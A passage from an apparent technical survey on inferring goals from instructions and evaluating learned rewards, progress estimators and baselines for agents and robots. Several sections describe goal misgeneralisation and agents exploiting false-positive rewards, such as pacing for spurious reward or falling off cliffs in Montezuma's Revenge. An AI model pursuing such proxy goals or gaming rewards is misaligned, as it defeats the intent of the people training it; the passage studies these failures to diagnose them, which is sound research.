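A program can also track the rival readings itself and update the probability of each as evidence comes in. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) did this for flight bookings in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*. In their example, a customer says "I'd like the JetBlue flight", and that flight is also expensive. The choice alone could mean that the customer prefers JetBlue or that they prefer expensive flights. But the customer could have said "the expensive flight" and didn't, which is evidence that the airline matters to them.

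The model assumes that people choose their words partly to get the right flight now and partly to describe their preferences:

P(u | θ, M) = α·P_action(u | θ, M) + (1 − α)·P_reward(u | θ)

Here u is the sentence, θ is the customer's preferences and M is the set of flights on offer. P_action is the probability that someone with those preferences would use the sentence to pick out their best flight. P_reward is the probability that they would use it to describe what they like in general. The weight α, which Lin and colleagues set to 0.5, measures how much the speaker cares about the current choice. Bayes' rule then turns the formula into a probability for each possible θ.

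To see what the second term adds, suppose a customer either likes JetBlue or likes expensive flights, with equal probability. Both kinds of customer want the same flight, so let P_action be 0.5 for both. Let P_reward be 0.8 for the JetBlue fan and 0.1 for the customer who likes expensive flights. Averaging the two terms gives the sentence a probability of 0.65 from the first customer and 0.30 from the second, which makes the JetBlue reading 68% likely. A model that used only the implied choice would stay at 50%.

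Lin and colleagues collected their data from pairs of people playing a game. One player had hidden preferences over eight features of a flight, and the other chose a flight from sets of three. In later rounds, the second player could either guess or ask for another sentence. Both players lost points for a wrong guess and earned extra points for a correct guess made without help, so asking carried a penalty, much as it does in the corridor calculation.

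The test used the inferred preferences to pick the customer's best flight from new sets of three, where guessing would succeed a third of the time. The full model was right 59.1% of the time, compared with 57.8% using only what the words described and 52.8% using only the choice they implied. Perfect knowledge of three of the eight preferences, with no knowledge of the rest, would give about the same accuracy as the full model. The evaluation used the 91 highest-scoring games, in which the players had communicated best, so ordinary customers might be harder to understand.

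A misread sentence does extra damage in this setting because it becomes false evidence about every later choice. The component that linked sentences to flights picked the right flight 74% of the time. Lin and colleagues reran the inference without the rounds in which it had picked wrong. After six sentences, held-out accuracy was 6% above the words-only model's, a lead 4% larger than before. Nobody could do this for real customers, because identifying the misread rounds requires knowing their true preferences. A booking site could get a similar benefit by letting customers click on the flight they mean.

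Zhi-Xuan and colleagues added what the person is doing at the time. Their assistant assumes that the person has a plan for both of them, carries out their own part, and mentions some of the assistant's part aloud. It then works backwards to the goal:

P(g, π | evidence) ∝ P(g, π) × Π_t P(u_t | s_t, π) × P(a_t | s_t, π)

In this formula, g is the goal, π is the joint plan, and Π_t means multiplying over all time steps. At step t, the situation is s_t, the person's action is a_t and anything they say is u_t. A planning algorithm supplies the probability of each action, and a language model estimates how likely the sentence is as a summary of the plan. If only one of the three red keys would help the player get past the door they are walking towards, plans that use that key fit both the player's movement and what they said.

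The assistant leaves its own past actions out of the formula it uses to infer the person's goal. Otherwise, it could conclude from not having moved yet that the person must want something that needs no help.

The assistant chooses actions that minimise the expected cost of reaching the goal, averaged over all the goals that are still possible. This sometimes lets it help without knowing the goal. In one puzzle, a player asks it to unlock a red door, but there are two red doors. The assistant opens the one that leads to both of the gems the player might want.

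On 30 puzzles, the assistant gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74. This fell to 0.55 without the person's actions and to 0.31 without the words. A hundred human participants averaged 0.67. A perfect score was impossible because some puzzles had no way to tell the goals apart. Assistants that took the instruction literally needed plans about 1.5 times as long. In a household simulator, the full method gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from words alone.

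Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote the puzzles themselves, and the simulated person generally followed the kind of joint plan that the assistant expected. The method also scores every possible goal one by one, which is feasible with four gems but not in an ordinary house. The assistant can't ask questions, a feature left to future work, so when the remaining goals call for incompatible actions, it can only choose the action it expects to work best.

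Language models vary a lot in how well they can do this without the formulas. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave several models a list of candidate goals and some or all of an agent's actions, and asked which goals were most likely. When the models were given every action, GPT-5.4's top choices included the true goal in 78.5% of problems. GPT-4o's did in 44.8%, hardly better than when it was given only a tenth of the actions. The small open model GPT-OSS-20B reached 96.9%, close to the 98.8% of a classical method that counts how many of each goal's necessary steps the agent has completed. The prompt asked for the scores before the explanation, which may have disadvantaged some models.

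### How well language models write formal goals

Many systems have a language model translate the instruction into a formal goal, which a person or program can then check. *Embodied Agent Interface* tests this step separately. The model gets a description of a scene and an instruction, and it has to list the conditions that should hold at the end, such as "the plate is in the dishwasher". The benchmark compares the list with a reference and calculates

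F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of correct conditions, FP the number of wrong additions and FN the number of omissions. The dishwasher goal has five conditions. A list that omits only the soap has four correct conditions and one omission, so its F1 is 8/9, or 0.89. A high score can therefore describe a goal that would leave the dishes dirty.

The original study tested 18 models on tasks from two household simulators, BEHAVIOR and VirtualHome. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best F1 on BEHAVIOR, at 82.7%, and o1-preview had the best on VirtualHome, at 42.7%. VirtualHome has vaguer goals, such as "work". GPT-4o found 59% of the required conditions there, but only 26% of the conditions it listed were in the reference. So adding extra conditions was a bigger problem than leaving out required ones, which fits the freezer example.

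Some of these errors would matter to a user, but others might not. When asked to "serve a meal", every model put the chicken on the table instead of on a plate. For "cleaning sneakers", every model omitted the condition that the shoes end up on the floor, which many people wouldn't consider part of the goal. The score measures agreement with the people who wrote the references, so it also reflects their habits.

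Results from the *NeurIPS 2025 Embodied Agent Interface Challenge*, a competition on the benchmark, also suggest that learning those habits helps. The best goal-interpretation scores were 99.6 out of 100 on BEHAVIOR and 65.4 on VirtualHome, according to *LLM-Based Control for Simulated Physical Reasoning* (Demirhan and Zadrozny, 2026). Both scores came from Qwen3 models that Pradeep and Sreekala had trained on examples checked with an evaluator (*Evaluator-Guided LLM Distillation for Embodied Agent Decision-Making*). Demirhan and Zadrozny's own entry, which used OpenAI models without extra training, scored 78.7 on BEHAVIOR and 22.1 on VirtualHome. The difference between those two scores isn't due to the simulator alone, because they used a smaller model for VirtualHome.

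*Embodied Agent Interface* also measured how misreading the goal affects planning. GPT-4o broke BEHAVIOR tasks into subgoals, and a search program filled in the actions. The plans succeeded 48% of the time when GPT-4o was given the correct goal and 38% of the time when it worked from its own interpretation of the instruction, so errors in reading the goal eliminated about a fifth of the successes. In a similar test, GPT-4o wrote the actions directly, and the simulator could execute 53% of its plans with the correct goal and 55% with its own interpretation, so checking only that a plan runs would not have revealed the problem.

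*Generate-then-Rank*, from November 2026, tries to improve the reading of a goal by generating several versions and choosing one. Lei and Liang first trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 274 VirtualHome examples. The model writes nine versions of the goal for each new instruction, and the method removes duplicates. Further training teaches the model to give better versions higher probabilities, and the method picks the version with the highest average probability per token (a word or piece of a word).

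On 68 examples of task types absent from the training data, the first round of training raised F1 from 0.258 to 0.716. Generating candidate goals and ranking them raised it only to 0.736. A perfect selector would have reached 0.823 with the same candidates, so the model often wrote a better goal than the one it chose. The remaining gap to 1 comes from conditions that no candidate got right. The larger DeepSeek-Reasoner scored 0.434 without extra training, but on all 342 examples and under different scoring rules, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

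The gain from ranking is too small to be confident about. It comes from one training run, and the researchers had inspected the 68 examples repeatedly during development. The candidates could also help a system decide what to ask the user. In the dishwasher example, the three distinct versions differed only in whether they included the soap and the cup, so a system could ask about those items instead of picking the most probable version.

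None of these goal-interpretation scores comes from the strongest models of late 2026, so they are better evidence of which mistakes to look for than of how often a current model would make them.

### Changing the wording

Many robots don't produce a written goal that a designer could check. A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and an instruction and directly outputs movements, so a designer can only test its behaviour. To test whether the model uses the words at all, the designer can replace a word in the instruction with a wrong one or blank out the whole instruction. Rewording the instruction without changing its meaning tests whether the model still behaves the same way.

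Chen and colleagues tested π0.5, the best vision-language-action model in their main comparison, by keeping an apple and a pan in the same place and varying only the instruction. The robot succeeded with "Put the red apple in the pan" and even with "apple on pan". It failed with "Onto the pan, place the apple" and with a version that called the apple "the fruit".

Adding or removing detail also changed the result. With "Put the apple away", the arm at first moved around without heading for the apple, and the robot failed. It failed again when the instruction named the objects but also specified the direction of approach, the alignment of the gripper and when to let go. Extra detail can make a policy perform worse, even though it would narrow down the goal for a person.

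Chen and colleagues' own system, which has Claude Opus 4.6 write a program for the robot, was much less sensitive to wording. It succeeded with almost every version, including "Put the apple away" and the one with too much detail. But it failed with a long, repetitive version that π0.5 handled.

Some of these failures may not mean that the robot misread its goal. The researchers don't report how many times they ran each wording, so bad luck could explain some of the results. "Put the apple away" doesn't mention the pan, so a robot that put the apple in a cupboard would have followed the instruction but failed the test. An arm that wanders may have no definite goal, whereas one that picks up the wrong object and places it neatly in the pan is much more likely to have misread the sentence.

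### When the reward is right and the agent learns the wrong goal

Suppose the interpreter reads "Fetch the red key" correctly and gives a reward of 1 for the red key and nothing for the blue one, but the red key is always in cell 10 during training. The policies "walk to the red key" and "walk right" then earn the same return in every episode. Both are optimal, so the agent could learn either, and position may well be easier to learn than colour. If somebody later swaps the keys, an agent that learned to walk right will go to the blue one.

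This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent behaves competently in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. It differs from reward hacking because the agent gets no reward for the blue key. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it with CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent earns a reward for collecting a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past the coin to the end.

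To catch this error, the designer has to test the trained agent in a layout that wasn't in its training. Checking the formal goal wouldn't reveal the error, because the formal goal is correct, and the user's answer would only repeat what the reward already specifies. The table of rival readings is as useful for this test as it is for testing an interpreter.

The remedy is more varied training. If the keys are swapped in 2% of episodes, "walk right" earns an average return of 0.643 and "walk to the red key" still earns 0.656. The two policies are no longer tied, but the difference is so small that training could end before the agent has learned to look at the colour. Swapping the keys in half of the episodes would lower the average return for "walk right" to 0.328 and make the mistake much easier to notice.

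An agent that uses the reward function to plan each time it acts is less vulnerable, because moving the red key changes the score of every plan. But if a learned model supplies the reward, that model can have the same problem. A model trained on successful runs that all ended at the right-hand end of the corridor may give high scores for reaching that end and ignore the key.

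## Checking the estimate of progress

Even when an agent has the right goal, its progress estimate can be wrong. The estimate should rise as the agent gets closer to the goal and fall when the agent undoes its own work. A value of 0.7 should mean the task is about 70% done. The estimate should also stay at zero while the agent does something unrelated. An estimate can meet one of these requirements and fail the others, so researchers test each one separately.

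### Order and size

The usual measure of order is *Spearman's rank correlation*. It replaces each estimate with its rank, does the same for the true progress, and compares the two lists. If there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of moments and d is the difference between the two ranks at each moment. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. For size, the usual measure is the *mean absolute error*, which is the average gap between the estimate and the true value, in either direction.

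Suppose the agent walks from cell 5 to the red key in cell 10, and its true progress is the fraction of the walk it has completed.

| | Cell 6 | Cell 7 | Cell 8 | Cell 9 | Cell 10 | Rank correlation | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True progress | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | | |
| Generous estimator | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Jumpy estimator | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.06 |

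The generous estimator gets the order exactly right, but a program that ended the run at an estimate of 0.9 would stop the agent one cell short of the key. The jumpy estimator is closer on average, but its estimate falls when the agent correctly steps from cell 6 to cell 7. An agent rewarded for each rise and penalised for each fall would lose reward for that step.

With real robots, nobody knows the true progress in every frame. Most researchers therefore use *value-order correlation*, the correlation between the estimates and the order of the frames, calculated on videos of successful runs. A model that only tracked elapsed time would get a perfect score. To catch such models, *RoboValue* (2026) runs the recorded states forwards and then backwards while the playback clock keeps going. The estimate should rise in the first half and fall in the second, and the test averages the correlations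 for the two halves. A model that only tracked time would get 1 and −1, for an average of 0.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* that correlation with time also penalises an estimator whose estimate correctly falls when the robot makes a mistake, such as dropping a bottle. They labelled the mistakes in 3,156 robot runs, 263 of which contained at least one, and built a target that falls during each mistake and then recovers. On a task with medicine bottles, their estimator had a slightly smaller average error than another estimator, SARM (3.3 points out of 100, against 3.5), but SARM had the better rank correlation (0.978 against 0.959). These figures partly measure how closely each estimator matches a convention, because a formula sets how fast the target falls.

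The biggest weakness of value-order correlation is that it ignores failed runs. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) compared their reward model, Robometer, with Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model. They had further trained Qwen3-VL, but not Robometer, on videos of robot failures and corrections. Qwen3-VL had the higher value-order correlation, 0.73 against 0.65. But as a reward it would hardly have distinguished success from failure, because its final scores for successful and failed runs differed by only 0.008 on average, compared with 0.141 for Robometer.

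Robometer learns from progress labels and from pairs of runs, where it picks the run that better fits the instruction. The pairs let it use failed attempts that nobody has scored frame by frame. On robots and scenes that were new to it, a version trained only on progress labels had a value-order correlation of 0.93, and its agreement with the true ranking of failed, partly successful and successful runs was 0.31 (Kendall's tau). Adding the comparisons and the failed runs raised the ranking agreement to 0.64 and the value-order correlation only to 0.94. When comparing two videos, a model may favour whichever video comes first. *Event2Reward* (2026) checks for this by repeating every comparison with the order reversed.

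Researchers test whether an estimator returns zero progress for unrelated behaviour by pairing a video with the instruction for a different task. Robometer and ReWiND also train on such pairs. A low score on mismatched pairs isn't enough by itself, because an estimator that always returned zero would pass.

### Comparing whole reward functions

Doubling every reward or adding potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged but can make the mean absolute error very large. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed the *EPIC distance* (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which neither change affects. It requires a true reward function, or a good substitute, to compare with the learned one.

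The first stage removes any shaping by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where the capital letters stand for randomly chosen states and actions, and E is the average over them. If shaping adds to the potential of s, the first term falls and the term −R(s, A, S′) rises by the same amount, so the change cancels. The second stage takes a sample of steps and calculates the correlation ρ between the two cleaned-up rewards. This is the Pearson correlation, which uses the values themselves and not their ranks. The distance is

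D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

It is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and scale, about 0.71 for unrelated rewards, and 1 for opposite ones.

Suppose the sample from the corridor has three steps: an ordinary one, one onto the blue key and one onto the red key. After the first stage, their true rewards are 0, 0 and 1. A learned reward with half credit for the blue key gives 0, 0.5 and 1, so ρ is 0.87 and D is 0.26. A learned reward that swaps the keys gives 0, 1 and 0, so ρ is −0.5 and D is 0.87. Adding the backwards potential, which pointed to the blue key, didn't change the best policy, and the resulting reward is at distance 0 from the plain one, even though the potential was badly wrong as a progress estimate.

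A small D limits the harm. Gleave and colleagues proved that an agent that follows the best policy for the learned reward loses at most

16·K·‖R‖·D / (1 − γ)

in true return. ‖R‖ measures the overall size of the true reward, and K, which is at least 1, is larger when the sample under-represents the steps that the best policies take. At γ = 0.9 the multiplier is at least 160‖R‖, so D has to be tiny before the bound guarantees much. A large D doesn't prove harm either. In an environment where actions have no effect, every policy does equally well under any reward.

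The random states in the first stage are also a problem for learned rewards. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC evaluates a learned reward on steps unlike those in the reward's training data, where its values may be inaccurate. EPIC is still in use, and Shen and colleagues scored their progress rewards with it.

### Rewarding the wrong behaviour and missing the right one

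A *false positive* rewards behaviour that doesn't satisfy the instruction, and a *false negative* fails to reward behaviour that does. Suppose a learned reward in the corridor detects the red key only half the time. Walking to the key is then worth 0.328 instead of 0.656, but it is still the best policy because nothing else earns a reward. False negatives like this mostly slow learning, although an agent that never gets a reward has nothing to learn from. If the learned reward instead always detects the key but also gives 0.1 for every step that ends in cell 3 or cell 4, the best policy changes. As with the earlier bonuses, pacing between those cells is worth more (1) than walking to the key (0.656), even though each false reward is only a tenth the size of the real one.

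Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023), in *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, tested how mistakes in rewarding progress affect an agent in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player must get a key past several hazards before leaving through a door. Their baseline agent, which received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, always learned to reach the goal. They then added rewards for following written instructions, using simulated rules so that they could control the mistakes. The agent still always succeeded when it had to complete each instruction fully and in order. Its success rate fell to 73% when partly matching behaviour earned half the reward. When it could also collect the rewards out of order, its success rate fell to 17% because it kept following the last instruction and walking to the door without the key.

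A real learned reward model also lowered the success rate to 17%. But in an easier room, agents with language rewards learned faster than the baseline, so the harm depended on the task. Huang and colleagues attribute the harm to rewards for partial matches, which narrow the gap between the returns of good and bad policies and so weaken each update toward the good ones.

The follow-up, *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), tested three environments with CLIP and a similar model for video. Two kinds of agent with language rewards scored 41% and 49% lower, on average, than an agent with only an exploration bonus. The researchers blame cosine similarity, which can rate "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" as nearly the same. The reward models also gave high scores to videos played in reverse and to instructions with a "not" added. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents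 received rewards for falling off cliffs.

To compare false negatives with false positives, Huang and colleagues started with a perfect reward for subgoals. They either removed some percentage of those rewards (false negatives) or added a single reward of 0.1 to the same percentage of irrelevant states (false positives), and the additions did more damage. The comparison isn't quite fair, because irrelevant states far outnumber subgoals, so equal percentages mean many more false positives than false negatives. For another simulation, the same paper repeats the 2023 results, which add no independent evidence.

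Their theory treats the language reward as a guess at each state's value and uses an earlier bound on the bias that such guesses introduce:

bias ≤ (1 − β)γ × (U + O)

U adds up the underestimates along the best policy's route, O adds up the overestimates along the agent's route, and a larger β gives the guesses less weight. If the guesses are cautious everywhere, O is at most zero. Overestimates can grow because the agent may change its route to visit more overrated states. According to the theorem, false positives increase the bias without limit, but the proof shows only that the bound on O has no simple formula. If the guesses lie between 0 and 1 and rewards are never negative, O can't exceed 1/(1 − γ). A looser bound on the bias also doesn't mean that the agent does worse.

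Huang and colleagues' remedy, BiMI, makes the reward stricter:

r = max(1{score ≥ q} − p, 0)

The first term is 1 if the similarity score reaches the threshold q and 0 otherwise. The agent can collect the reward only once per instruction. The researchers set q so that about 90% of known correct examples would pass. The second term, p, is the instruction's share of all recent detections. The reward for an instruction that accounts for 60% of them is therefore 0.4 instead of 1, so a detector that fires too often produces less reward.

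With one of the reward models, BiMI tripled the score in Minigrid, a set of grid-world mazes, from 12.4 to 37.5. In Montezuma's Revenge it raised the score from 0.142 to 0.162. But in Crafter, a survival game, it lowered the score from 9.4 to 8.0, because p penalised actions the agent has to repeat, such as drinking water. Combining BiMI with the exploration bonus is a harder test, because the language reward has to improve on exploration alone. With the same reward model, the combination scored 0.267 in Montezuma's Revenge, against 0.174 for the bonus alone. The gain in Minigrid was small (57.7 against 55.5), and in Crafter the combination did far worse (11.0 against 19.7). The fixed instructions may explain some of the loss in Crafter, since they didn't cover what to do when zombies attacked.

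Newer models that can answer questions about a video still make both kinds of error. *RoboReward* (2026) describes Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 giving 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer, and 5 out of 5 to one that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it belonged. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a robot trained only on a vision-language model's rewards earned increasing rewards but never completed a nut-assembly task. *VLAW* (2026) uses a threshold similar to BiMI's, counting a run as successful only if the model's probability of answering "yes" is above 0.8. This sharply reduced false positives on 40 runs that people had labelled.

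False positives aren't always worse than false negatives. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a theoretical study of language-model training, divides reward errors into harmful, benign and beneficial ones by their effect on learning. A false positive in a state the agent never visits doesn't affect learning, and one that draws the agent toward the goal can help. A fixed set of videos may therefore miss the errors that matter, because the agent will look for high-scoring states that nobody recorded. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes a benchmark called CriticHack that tests for such errors by training a policy against a frozen reward model.

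### Knowing which step is under way

In a long task, an estimator can interpret the instruction correctly and see the scene clearly but still estimate progress badly because it has lost track of what has already happened. *ProgressCompass* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) studied this with a benchmark of 24 robot tasks and 120 recorded episodes. The current image alone doesn't show how much of each task is done. Some tasks depend on a fact that is no longer visible, such as which mat a block came from. Others have steps in a fixed order, and the image doesn't show which ones are complete. In others, the robot repeats an action, such as pressing a button eight times.

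The researchers tested five progress models, each with and without help. Without help, a model received the whole instruction. With help, it received the instruction for the current step, including any missing fact, and scored only the part of the video showing that step. People had marked where each of the 552 steps began and ended. The table gives the mean absolute error on a scale from 0 to 100.

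| Model | Whole instruction | Current step, true starting level | Current step, model's own starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgressLM | 18.0 | 4.2 | 16.7 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 15.6 | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| Robometer | 25.4 | 4.9 | 11.4 |
| TOPReward | 31.0 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| VLAC | 24.4 | 4.5 | 17.1 |

With the true starting level, the error fell by 77 to 82%. Zhang and colleagues also tried a weaker form of help, called *self-chained*. Each model still received the right step, but started from its own estimate at the end of the previous step. If a task has five steps worth 20 points each and a model adds only 16 for each completed step, it finishes at 80 instead of 100. This help reduced the error by 7 to 70%. ProgressLM's rank correlation was 0.99 with either kind of help, so almost all of its remaining error was in the size of the estimates.

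The larger reductions depend partly on how the test works. An episode has 4.6 steps on average, so a typical step covers about 22 points. If every step counted equally and progress within each step was even, a program that always answered "halfway through the current step" would be wrong by about 5.4 points on average. The five models' errors with full help range from 3.4 to 6.7. Most of the improvement could therefore come from the correct step and starting level rather than from the models' ability to measure progress within a step.

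A theorem in the same work separates the two sources of error. In a task with K equal steps, let a be the number of the step under way and x the fraction of it completed. True progress is

p = ((a − 1) + x)/K

An estimator that places the robot in step k, with a fraction y completed, is off by ((k − a) + (y − x))/K. If k is right, only the *local error* y − x is left, and it can't exceed one step. If k is wrong, the total error is at most (|k − a| + 1)/K. Averaging over the video gives

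average error ≤ (position term + local term)/K

Suppose the robot is halfway through the third of eight button presses, so p is 0.31. An estimate that puts the press at 90% complete is off by 0.05, and one that puts the robot halfway through the fifth press is off by 0.25.

The theorem also gives a minimum error for any estimator that uses only the instruction and the current image. If the same image occurs equally often at two levels of progress, the estimator must give the same answer for both, so its average error is at least half the gap between them. This minimum doesn't apply to models that use the whole video, but in experiments those models also misjudged how far the task had progressed.

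ProgressCompass is a loop meant to supply the missing help automatically. A vision-language model takes the current frame and a record of completed steps, then describes the next step and how the scene should look once that step is finished. An unmodified Robometer scores the frames since the step began. A second vision-language model checks whether the step is complete, and a text-only controller updates the record and starts the next round.

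The loop lowered Robometer's error from 25.4 to 9.3 and raised its rank correlation from 0.53 to 0.93. This is 78% of the improvement from the human annotations. When the checking model didn't receive the description of the finished scene, the error rose to 17.5, and the number of episodes that stalled on an unconfirmed step rose from 7 to 40. The loop is slow, taking nearly two minutes per episode, or 40 seconds when several run in parallel.

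Zhang and colleagues also built 15 tests in which the video and the instruction didn't match. When the video stopped early, the loop was off by 7.3 points and Robometer alone by 32.7. When the instruction came from an unrelated task, the loop correctly stayed at zero, while Robo-Dopamine was off by 49.1. VLAC also stayed at zero, but this isn't evidence that it detected the mismatch, because it ended at −63.8 when the instruction was correct.

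Mistaking the current step can resemble either misreading the goal or misjudging the distance to it. In the button task, the estimator has the right goal but the wrong count, which is close to a progress error. In the mat task, the missing fact determines where the block should go, so getting it wrong is much more like misreading a goal. The large drop in error therefore doesn't show that misreading a goal does more harm than misjudging progress. The study also scores estimates and trains no policies, so it doesn't measure how much intended reward an agent would lose.

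### From a better estimate to a better policy

In their survey of progress rewards, Zhang and colleagues warn that a reward can improve a policy without representing progress faithfully, and that an accurate estimator may still be unsuitable for controlling a robot. Robometer is an example of the first possibility. It was off by 25 points on the long tasks in ProgressCompass, but Liang and colleagues used it to train robots successfully on shorter ones. In simulation, they chose two tasks that a robot could eventually master with a reward given only for success, so better progress estimates mainly saved time. Versions of Robometer with better ranking scores trained the robot faster, and with the best version it needed a quarter to half as much practice as with the success-only reward.

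On a real robot arm, the errors affected the success rate as well as speed. After up to 45 minutes of practice with Robometer's rewards, the robot's success rate rose from 20% to 85% (17 of 20 attempts). With the rival model RoboReward, it reached 55% (11 of 20). RoboReward often gave the maximum reward for an unrelated action, such as picking up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. These were false positives about the goal, which an estimator could produce even if it judged distance perfectly.

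A second test used a two-stage task in which the reward model also decided when the robot should move to the second stage. Robometer raised the success rate from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%. Liang and colleagues attribute RoboReward's failure to both inaccurate rewards and unreliable switching between stages, so the result doesn't show how much of the failure came from misjudging the stage alone.

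## Setting a ceiling and a floor with oracle and zero-reward baselines

A success rate such as Robometer's 85% is hard to interpret by itself. Suppose an agent in the corridor fetches the requested key in 70% of tests. If half the requests are for the red key, an agent that ignores the request and always walks right to the red key succeeds 50% of the time, so 70% shows that the request has some influence. If nine in ten requests are for the red key, always walking right succeeds 90% of the time, which is better than the agent's 70%.

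A *floor* is the score of an agent that lacks the thing under test, and a *ceiling* is the score of an agent that has a perfect version of it. The method's position between them is

share of the gap recovered = (method − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If an agent given the true goal succeeds 90% of the time on the even mix of requests, because it sometimes runs out of time, the share is (70 − 50)/(90 − 50), or 0.5. If the floor is instead an agent that moves at random and succeeds 20% of the time, the share is (70 − 20)/(90 − 20), or 0.71. The second share is higher for the same agent because it includes what the agent gained by walking purposefully, as well as what it gained by using the request.

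The share can be negative or greater than 1, and it becomes unstable when the gap is small. With a floor of 90% and a ceiling of 95%, the agent's share is −4, and each extra percentage point of success raises it by 0.2, compared with 0.025 for the original gap of 40 points.

### What each ceiling holds fixed

Researchers use "oracle" for several different ceilings. One is an agent trained on the *true reward*, with the same learning algorithm, observations and training budget as the method being tested. Since only the reward differs, the gap between the two agents shows how much performance the method loses through its reward, whether that reward represents the wrong goal or measures progress inaccurately.

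An agent given the *true goal* also keeps the method's progress estimator, and only the output of φ changes. *Embodied Agent Interface* ran this kind of test by giving GPT-4o the correct goal.

A *scripted controller* is a program written by hand for the task, and it can read the exact position of every object from the simulator. It replaces the reward, the learned policy and the camera. It shows that the task is possible, but the gap between its score and the agent's reflects every weakness in the agent's perception and learning, as well as in the reward.

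Suppose a method succeeds 55% of the time and the floor is 40%. The ceiling is 70% with the true goal, 85% with the true reward and 98% with a scripted controller. The method has recovered 50%, 33% or 26% of the gap between floor and ceiling, depending on which of these its designers choose as the oracle.

### When the oracle isn't an upper bound

An oracle baseline is the policy that training on the true reward produces, which may be far from optimal. Another agent can therefore earn a higher true return than the oracle, though none can beat the optimal policy for the true reward.

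GoalLadder, a method that ranks images to find a target, clearly outperformed the oracle that Zakharov and Whiteson had introduced as an upper bound. This happened on Drawer Open, a task from Meta-World, a benchmark for simulated robot arms. The oracle agent sometimes learned to reach the drawer but not to pull the handle. Meta-World's hand-written reward gives reward for progress as well as completion, so an agent can get stuck after collecting the early rewards. The size of the difference is uncertain because each method had only three training runs.

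Text2Reward, in which GPT-4 writes the reward code, produced similar results. On 4 of 17 tasks, its rewards did better than the expert-written rewards that Xie and colleagues used as their oracle. With GPT-4's rewards, agents learned faster on two of these tasks and succeeded more often on the other two, one of which was again Drawer Open. The comparison favoured the experts' rewards, because the researchers tuned the learning settings for them and reused those settings for GPT-4's.

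The best reward for learning a task can differ from the task's correct definition. A test that returns 1 when the drawer is open defines the task, while a reward for moving the gripper towards the handle helps an agent learn it. Both studies trained their oracle agents on detailed hand-written rewards and then reported success rates, so those agents weren't maximising the number in the comparison. These results therefore don't mean that a language model knew better than the experts what an open drawer is.

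A weak oracle makes a method look better than it is. If a method scores 70%, the floor is 50% and the oracle reaches 80%, the method has recovered 0.67 of the gap between the floor and the oracle. If a scripted controller then reaches 100%, the method has recovered only 0.4 of the larger gap. An exact upper bound is available only when the environment is small enough to solve, like the corridor.

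### What each floor leaves in place

Floors differ as much as ceilings do, because an agent can succeed for reasons that have nothing to do with its reward.

| Floor | What it removes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | Learning, the agent's initial weights and its training data | The chance of succeeding by accident |
| Zero reward | All information in the reward | Initial weights, training data, exploration and any caution built into the algorithm |
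| Random reward | Any link between reward and behaviour | Everything a zero reward leaves, plus updates that keep changing the policy |
| Deliberately wrong reward | Correct information, which misleading information replaces | The whole training process, and anything the wrong reward shares with the right one |
| Goal-agnostic policy | The instruction | Skills that help with every goal, and habits from the training data |

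A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so the result depends on how the algorithm breaks ties. If a planner in the corridor breaks ties by choosing the first action on its list, "left", it will always fetch the blue key. Its success rate will be 0% if every request is for the red key and 100% if every request is for the blue one, even though the reward is the same in both cases.

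A goal-agnostic policy can set a much higher floor than random actions. If a kitchen robot's training data nearly always show it opening the drawer, a policy trained without using the instruction will open the drawer too, and succeed whenever somebody asks for that. Only tests with other instructions in the same kitchen would reveal that it ignores the instruction.

### Good policies from wrong rewards

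The zero-reward floor can be surprisingly high in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true reward multiplied by −1. Across about 16,000 agents and five algorithms, many agents still performed well, and some did better than agents trained on the true reward.

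The explanation begins with *pessimism*. An offline algorithm can't check what happens after an action that nobody recorded, so many algorithms assume that it would be bad. One of them, PEVI, gives each action a penalty proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the action appears in the data for that situation. An action with 100 recordings therefore has a tenth of the penalty of an action with one. Li and colleagues proved that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves this problem:

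maximise the return in the recorded rewards, subject to staying within the recorded situations and actions

They call the resulting tendency to stay within the data a "survival instinct". It leads to good behaviour only if the data are biased so that staying within them also means doing the task well.

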